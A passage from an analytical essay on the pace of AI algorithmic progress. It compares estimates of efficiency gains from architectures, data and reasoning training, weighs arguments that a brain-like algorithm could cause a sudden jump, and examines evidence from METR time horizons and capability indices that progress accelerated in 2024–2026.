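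Both rates are correct for the same models. The 63% is based on how much compute the developer would need if it went back to LSTMs, which no developer is considering. A forecaster usually wants to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's, and the comparison with LSTMs doesn't show that.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* had already found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether it was measured at an easy or a difficult level of performance. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to match the best current models, so at a high enough level of performance, algorithms seem to account for all the progress.

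Effective compute has the same weakness, because a starting date before 2017 makes later algorithmic progress look faster than a starting date after 2017 does. Multiplying the 5x a year from compute by the 3x from algorithms also treats the two as independent, which they aren't if much of the 3x comes from running old discoveries at larger scale.

### How firm is the reconstruction?

The measured small-scale results are fairly convincing, but the 3,360x figure is an extrapolation. None of the experiments used much more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the 2023 budget was over four orders of magnitude larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, describes a similar extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper as heroic.

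Small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. That range includes the original 22,000x, so the closeness of the two totals only weakly supports either. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total throughout, so their large share is a more robust finding than the total itself.

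The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. For a long time, plain gradient descent similarly seemed far worse than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, for training Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly removed the difference. The figure for Chinchilla rebalancing has a different weakness, because it assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice.

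Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the reconstruction implies. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, though they disagree about its size, with one estimating 7x at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other 20x at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

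Sanderson and colleagues found a similar division in their own experiments. Several improvements that don't depend on scale gave small models a combined gain of up to 3.5x. Improvements that were expected to depend on scale made the smallest models worse and made little difference to somewhat larger ones. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject the best one.

The reconstruction stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and the reasoning models that developers have since built with it. Its most serious omission may be the lack of experiments on training data.

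### Better data

A model trained on carefully chosen text can reach a given score with less compute, and the usual methods count this as algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes by experiment. They chose a published recipe to represent each year's methods, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and a public text dataset to represent each year's data. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data brought a gain of 12.0x and better recipes 3.7x, so data supplied about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic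 scale.

Together, the two improvements produced a measured gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give 44x, so the improvements overlap, as those in the ablations did.

Progress in data was uneven. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the Pile's extra variety may not have helped with those. The ranking might have been different on a programming test. A yearly rate of progress for data therefore depends even more on the choice of test than a rate for algorithms does.

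All of the recipes in this experiment were Transformers, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that the Transformer was the largest single algorithmic gain. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work went into making huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them onto many chips, and a small experiment doesn't measure those benefits.

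It is less clear whether data matters as much for large models. Patel and Han think that a small model can learn only a limited amount, so the choice of data matters more than it does for a large model with capacity to spare. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. But the effect of better data doesn't vanish quickly as models grow. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes Nvidia runs that trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of words), which works out at nearly 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each. With the same budget, models averaged 60.1 on ten tasks when trained on the best of three data collections and 53.2 when trained on the worst, FineWeb-Edu, which was itself carefully filtered. This difference was larger than the gain from the new architecture the paper was testing. In the small-scale setting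 of *AutoData* (2026), replacing FineWeb-Edu with a newer collection cut the time needed to reach a target score by about 27%.

The cost of matching GPT-2 roughly shows how the sources of progress combine. Training it cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat later reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600x less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that 8x of this came from better data, 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from software better fitted to the hardware. These are guesses made to fit the total, but they show that the total can be large without any single source being very large.

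Some of the gain from data actually comes from uncounted compute. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the accounting usually leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability and used 3% of the compute. Distillation provides existing abilities with less compute, which is different from reaching new ones.

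### Rival estimates of the yearly rate

The *Rosetta Stone* paper gave higher estimates than any of these experiments. Its estimate of 6x a year was based on the most capable models of each period, but a company can build one of these by spending more on compute while using ordinary methods. When the paper instead followed the models with the best training methods, judged by how capable they were for their compute, its central estimate rose to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x. Both estimates assume that the gains don't depend on scale.

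Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises an objection that applies to nearly every estimate based on existing models. Companies choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms get by with less data, data will look less useful than it is, and the fit will overestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, the fit will underestimate it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%.

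Whitfill found a sign that the 2024 estimate is too high. In the scaling law above, β measures how much extra data helps. Controlled experiments put it at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so their rate could be about nine times too high. Taken literally, this would mean the required compute halves about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and a correction that large seems unlikely. Patel and Han avoided this bias by choosing their models' sizes themselves, and they still found that the required compute halves about every 18 months.

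| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes for small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction relative to an LSTM, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical fit to language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
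| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Models with the best methods for their compute | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| Anson Ho's own guess, for Epoch AI | All training, including the stages after pre-training | 10x (2x to 50x) |

The estimates measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense. Controlled experiments give the low figures, partly because small models miss gains that appear only at scale. The high figures include some of the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened, but they are based on a few models whose compute is often uncertain. Ho himself finds the high figures puzzling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At 10x a year, its methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs are not that different.

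About 3x a year still seems a reasonable central figure for extrapolating the trend, provided compute keeps growing. It is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with compute held fixed. We can also infer little from it about how often large discoveries arrive, because one architecture and one correction could have produced most of the measured gain.

The mix of improvements may also be changing. According to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), developers mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024. By mid-2025, Millidge saw large laboratories adopting bigger architectural changes, a new optimizer, Muon, starting to displace AdamW, and reinforcement learning beginning to work.

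## Could a single discovery cause a jump?

The Transformer shows that one discovery can change both the level and the pace of AI progress. Another discovery's effect on the trend would depend on what it changed.

### What a discovery would have to change

Most improvements in training divide the compute needed by a roughly fixed factor. A change in the scaling exponent, which sets how quickly a model's errors shrink as compute grows, would be worth more. Suppose a new design had an exponent of 0.12, compared with 0.093 for the modern Transformer, and the two performed equally well at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. By the formula in the previous section, the new design's compute-equivalent gain would roughly double with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 55x at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer who switched a frontier training run to it would jump ahead by about a year and a half. Progress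 would then be faster too, because each further increase in compute would improve performance more.

Changes of this kind seem rare. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice between Adam and plain gradient descent made little difference to the exponent, and they cite earlier studies in which it also varied little between architectures.

A discovery could instead reduce the data a model needs, which would matter most where data is scarce. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) gives robotics as an example. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI models to perform complex, open-ended tasks.

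Another possibility is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment. A language model can learn a new notation from one example in a conversation, but its parameters stay the same, so what it learned doesn't carry over to the next conversation. A model that kept what it learned could improve between releases.

Finally, a discovery could make better use of compute at run time, when a model answers a question. Reasoning models do this, and they are the most recent test of how much one discovery can achieve.

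### Reasoning models

OpenAI previewed the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Before answering, it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. It learned to do this well partly through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

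This method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In 500 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 39% chance of at least one success. A model that solves it once in a million tries has a 0.05% chance, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. Forethought gives this as one reason to think the method works badly, or not at all, below a certain scale.

Ho and Berg estimated the size of the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would need about 9 times as much as GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate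 of the gain was about 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

Effective compute is growing 15x a year, so a 10x gain equals about ten months of growth and a 100x gain about 20 months. The advance that was probably the largest of recent years therefore moved the trend forward by less than a year on the central estimate.

Some of that gain came from using more computation at run time. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's early reasoning model, produced 10 to 20 times as much text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to its improvement. The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

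The benefits were broad, but about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. One benchmark that showed little improvement tests whether a model can guess where a photograph was taken. This kind of training works best when answers are easy to check, as they tend to be on benchmarks, so the gain on ordinary work may be smaller.

DeepSeek and Anthropic both released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's preview. According to a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable problems became a central part of training for every frontier model during 2025.

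### The argument from the brain

A much larger jump could come from an undiscovered algorithm. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed case for one. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that large language models will never become AGI. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex, running on something like a single gaming graphics chip. He guesses that the algorithm would need at most two years and 30 person-years of further research to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing humans.

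If he is right, the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. Forecasters could not predict such a jump from a trend in effective compute. His argument depends on the brain having a much better algorithm, on that algorithm being fairly simple, and on its effects arriving suddenly.

### Is the brain's algorithm better?

By adulthood a person has heard or read about 200 million tokens, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million or more times as many.

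The brain also uses little energy, about 20 watts, or roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours over 18 years. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use nearly 900 times as much, even at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, the figure for today's chips in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). But the brain's efficiency may come more from its neurons than from the algorithm they run, and better software can't make a chip's hardware as efficient as neurons.

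Compute is a fairer comparison. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like algorithm would need even less, about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or a thousandth of the compute that trained GPT-4.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the difference in how much data people and deep learning systems need has ordinary explanations. One is that people usually bring prior knowledge to a new task. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, finishing took more than 20 minutes.

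Another explanation is that brains probably learn from imagined experience. EfficientZero V2, a successor to the Atari program from the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play per game, its average score is above the human baseline, although it still does badly at some games that require a lot of exploration.

The essay also points to the brain's size. It has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in one of the largest models, and bigger models need less data. But the scaling law from the previous section limits how much size can explain. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters *N* and data *D*, the two terms of the loss satisfy

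α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

With infinitely many parameters, the first term of the loss, *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup>, would disappear. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returned to its old level, which means the model could make do with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

With the Chinchilla paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model of the current kind would close only a small part of the gap.

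Evolution can't easily explain the rest. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to hold the parameters of a trained frontier model, which take up terabytes. The vast amount that children see and hear doesn't seem essential either, since people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else.

So the brain probably does have a better way of learning from data, but that method wouldn't necessarily need less compute on a chip. EfficientZero V2 can learn from so little play because it does a lot of computation on each moment of play. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most ways of closing the gap similarly use more computation to learn from less data, and estimates that training AGI would take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer chip can provide.

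Byrnes replies in the comments that his estimate comes mainly from what he thinks the brain computes, not from how little data it needs. He also says that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. That is a good reason to believe known algorithms are missing something, but it is weak evidence that the missing part would fit on a gaming chip.

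### Is it simple?

Byrnes describes the cortex as roughly 100 million copies of one unit, each with about six layers. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with this same design.

An idea that is short to describe can still take a long time to find. One reader replied that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, though developing it took many years of research. Another suggested that the brain might combine about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each was presumably useful when it appeared, and an AI system with only some of them should be useful too.

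But researchers may not find the parts in the order they evolved. As a third reader pointed out, engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might not have a working engine until the last piece is in place.

### Would it arrive suddenly?

Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which Byrnes thinks gets them quickly to roughly human level but not far beyond. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, he argues, it would be nearly finished, and more training would take it past human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

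The same analogy can support a slower transition. One reply uses the published training curves of AlphaGo Zero, a related program, to estimate that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If compute grows 5x a year, that increase would take about two to three and a half years. A company that already had a large data centre available could make the transition much sooner.

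According to the reply, someone would also get an inefficient version working on a large cluster more than a year before an efficient one fits on a gaming chip. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he doesn't see one. Efficiency could be that bottleneck. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, and researchers cut that by a factor of three each year, the recent rate of algorithmic progress, they would need more than six years to match the brain's efficiency.

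Another objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes grants that such cases are unusual, but says that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. He also compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. AI later helped to prove it, in November 2026. The comparison still works, because the proof took more than 160 years to find, but it is now easier to imagine AI systems finding the missing algorithm themselves.

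Byrnes expected his new kind of AI to arrive "probably" 5 to 25 years after 2025. If he is right about the rest of his argument, and the probability is spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, the chance is about 5% each year. Doubts about part of his argument should lower that number, but ruling it out entirely would be overconfident, because nobody has shown that the brain's method is out of reach.

### How much room is left?

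Forethought estimates that training could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, with a range of 9 to 15. The first five are the gap between the 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP used to train a hypothetical future model and the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime. The other four to ten would come from improving on the brain, which spends little time on focused study and evolved within biological limits. These are largely guesses that researchers gave in interviews.

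The estimate depends heavily on its starting point. If a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can match a person, the first gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total from 12 to 9.

The table shows what gains of various sizes would be worth if they came all at once, with effective compute growing 15x a year. The second and third rows start from a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and assume it is about as capable as a person.

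| Discovery | Compute-equivalent gain | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, central estimate | 10x | 0.85 |
| Training as efficient as a human lifetime | 100x | 1.7 |
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like algorithm | 5,000x | 3.1 |
| All the room that Forethought estimates | 10<sup>9</sup>x to 10<sup>15</sup>x | 7.7 to 12.8 |

AI Impacts counted a jump as a moderate discontinuity only if it amounted to at least ten years of progress at once. To meet that threshold, a single discovery would have to achieve nearly all of the estimated room for improvement. A jump of two or three years is much easier to imagine, and it would still make most forecasts wrong.

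### From discovery to effect

Even a very good idea may look bad in small models. One example is sparse attention, in which a Transformer compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. It was about half as efficient as the standard method in the smaller of the two models Sanderson and colleagues trained.

Suppose a new method is half as efficient as its rival at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and its relative efficiency grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did against the LSTM. It would match its rival at about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and be about 230 times as efficient at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

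Poor results at small scale delay a discovery, but they can also make the eventual jump larger. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. As more researchers get access to large amounts of compute, they should become less likely to miss such ideas.

The tests can be expensive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also by Byrnes, suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 partly because finding the mistake required many large training runs.

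Then engineers have to make the method run well. Byrnes guesses that tuning can make a hasty first implementation about 20 times faster on the same hardware. A discovery with a true gain of 10x could therefore start out at half the speed of a well-tuned rival method. Mixture-of-experts took especially long to make efficient. The basic idea dates from 1991, and researchers applied it to language models in 2017, but using it at scale required ways to share the work evenly among the experts and to spread the experts over many chips.

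Secrecy can hide a jump from everyone outside one company. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements. He puts most at about 1.2x, some at about 2x, and one "every once in a while" at about 10x. If companies keep these improvements secret and find them at different times, progress across the field will look smoother than progress at any single company.

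Some of Amodei's multipliers may not be new progress. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, drops to 40% when it buys more chips, then gets back to 60% through engineering. The company might record the recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, although the growth in compute already includes it.

### Candidates in 2026

Much of the search for a successor to the Transformer aims to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as many comparisons. State-space models, such as Mamba, and linear attention instead compress the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. However, the memory may lose a detail the model needs later.

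Hybrid designs combine the two approaches. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites many of them, including Samba, Griffin and Zamba. *HydraHead* (2026) proposes another and cites newer efficient designs such as Mamba-3 and Kimi Linear. Several of the cited methods convert an existing Transformer into a hybrid instead of training a new model from scratch. This makes a new design cheaper to adopt and means it can be one more upgrade within the existing trend.

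These designs could greatly reduce the compute needed per token for long documents and long chains of thought, but that is different from improving the scaling exponent. One person replying to Byrnes observes that several alternatives, including Mamba and RWKV, match the Transformer without clearly beating it, and takes this as a sign that they all share some bottleneck, so that most gains still come from scale.

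Continual learning has further to go. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that it will need a learned world model for planning and a way to compress recent experience into the parameters. Both would take a lot of computation for each new experience. A commenter on the essay says there is still no prototype of human-like learning that only needs scaling up. The commenter adds that somebody could invent one at any time, and it could then reach frontier models within a year, as reinforcement learning did.

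### Do theorems help?

AI systems settled several famous questions in mathematics and complexity theory in 2026, but none of the answers is known to have made training faster. The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. Results in complexity theory often show that a problem is hard, which rules out shortcuts.

A faster way to multiply matrices looks like a better prospect, because matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training. The ordinary method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81. Mathematicians have since lowered it to below 2.38.

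The methods with the lowest exponents have such large overheads that they would save time only for matrices far bigger than any that people use. Strassen's method is more practical, but each round saves at most one multiplication in eight and requires more additions, which move more data through memory. It also tends to increase rounding errors, and AI chips have circuits built specifically for the ordinary method. Two rounds would speed up the calculation by a factor of 1.3 at best. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, repeating the method until only single numbers remain would give a speedup of 6.5 if the additions took no time. That equals about eight months of growth in effective compute, and the gain on real hardware would be much smaller.

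Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a method can speed up training without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in chunks that fit into a chip's small, fast memory. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 1x by the strict definition, but it cut the training time for the larger of the two models that Sanderson and colleagues trained from 484 minutes to 320.

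## Has the trend already steepened?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, at least on tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. For Anthropic's models, the speed-up seems to have come in late 2025. Open-ended work is harder to measure, and the companies' own records of it look much less impressive.

### Time horizons since 2024

The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but most of the growth came late. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for several periods, on the original 170 tasks and on a revised set of 228. The last column is calculated from the revised figures.

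| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Growth since 2024 was about 10x a year on the original tasks, so the change in tasks accounts for much of the 17x. The revised tasks made the trend steeper by lowering early points and raising later ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

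The scale may also have exaggerated the speed-up, because task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Models crossed that range between 2023, when GPT-4 managed under 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. But growth stayed fast beyond that range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every 3.7 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

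METR's estimate for the next model shows how noisy measurements of longer horizons are. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon could be anywhere from the same as Opus 4.5's to 12 times as long.

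The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, which left too few failures to show precisely at what task length it fails half the time. People had also completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long people would take on the rest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and also points to a possible bias that nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than the estimate.

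In METR's update of 20 November 2026, which adds much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10x growth a year. This is longer than the 89 days in the table, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that progress slowed. The new estimate also shows no sign of a further speed-up in 2026.

### The same bend in the ECI

Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, and that the growth rate of time horizons rose by 40% that October. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted straight and curved lines to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

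Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. On that basis, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months and 6 points is one every 10 months, so ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. They aren't independent, though, because both rely on tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning training helps most.

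Reasoning training seems to have caused more than a one-time jump, because the index kept climbing at the higher rate. One explanation is that reinforcement learning gave developers something new to scale up from a very low base. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and that amount then grows 25x a year while total compute grows 5x. The share rises from 1% to 5% to 25% in two years, and a third year at that pace would take 125% of the developer's total training compute.

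For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows little sign of that so far.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company restricted access to it. Todd noted soon afterwards, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos appeared to make six months' progress in two on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's public index. Outside estimates that convert the score to the public index put Mythos on the industry's trend. Both can be true, because Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may have caught up.

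Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9x) with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3x) with a break at Opus 4.6. The 4.3x estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos.

Todd thought the most plausible explanations were that Mythos was a fluke or that Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. That would be more than enough to explain the jump. When effective compute grows 15x a year, being four months ahead of schedule takes only about 2.5 times as much compute as the trend would have supplied. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old AECI trend. If size explains the jump, Anthropic used up some of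 its future growth early and can't repeat the step every two months.

Another possibility on Todd's list is that models are learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that work for tasks of any length. If so, progress on long tasks should keep accelerating. One reader objected that a junior programmer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years. Todd also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster, but thought the effect was still too small to explain Mythos.

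We can't tell from a single model whether the AECI jumped once or began rising faster. Suppose it was rising 15 points a year when Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. The table compares a 5.5-point jump at Mythos with a growth rate that doubled from November onward.

| Points gained since November 2025 | Early April 2026 | Late July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 5.5 | 10 | 15 |
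| Jump at Mythos, then the old rate | 11 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| Growth doubles in November 2025 | 11 | 20 | 30 |

In April the jump and the faster rate predict the same score. By July they are 4.5 points apart, which is still hard to detect because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models are often 3 to 7 points wide. After a year the gap is 9.5 points, and a few models should be enough to tell the two apart.

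Results from later models suggest that the rate of progress has changed, at least at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main figure from METR's study inside the company, which included unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and concludes that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. Some of the points may be versions of the same underlying model, in which case there is less evidence than the number of points suggests.

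So Anthropic's rate has probably risen, by somewhere between 1.6x and 1.9x, and Mythos may have been a jump as well.

### One speed-up or two?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the apparent doublings in the speed of AI progress in 2024 and 2025 were separate speed-ups at two companies, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 break in the ECI to OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year. They sped up by about the same amount in late 2025 and then took over the frontier.

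nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's break is simply the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The timing is a difficulty for this idea, because Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025. The delay would have to be in how much compute it spent on such training. If that is the explanation, Anthropic's faster growth should fade once the spending can't rise any further as a share of the total.

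OpenAI's own data show a much sharper break. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity (the loss on predicting text) of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

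A backlog of improvements could explain this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research paying off at once. The company could then apply those improvements together and use compute it had been unable to use well. On this account, the steep stretch is a jump spread over a few models, and the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out.

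The break also barely shows in the finished models' capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why the ECI and the MCI, a capability index in METR's November update, stayed on trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text. A model might predict the next word much better than its predecessor but benefit less from a long chain of thought.

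Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief scientist points out in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is a good early sign of how strong a model will be after pre-training, but a sevenfold change in its slope does not mean that the pace of AI progress has changed sevenfold.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

All of these measures use tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. He converts models' ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. For the companies' own models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, overshoots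 the companies' data by a factor of more than 100.

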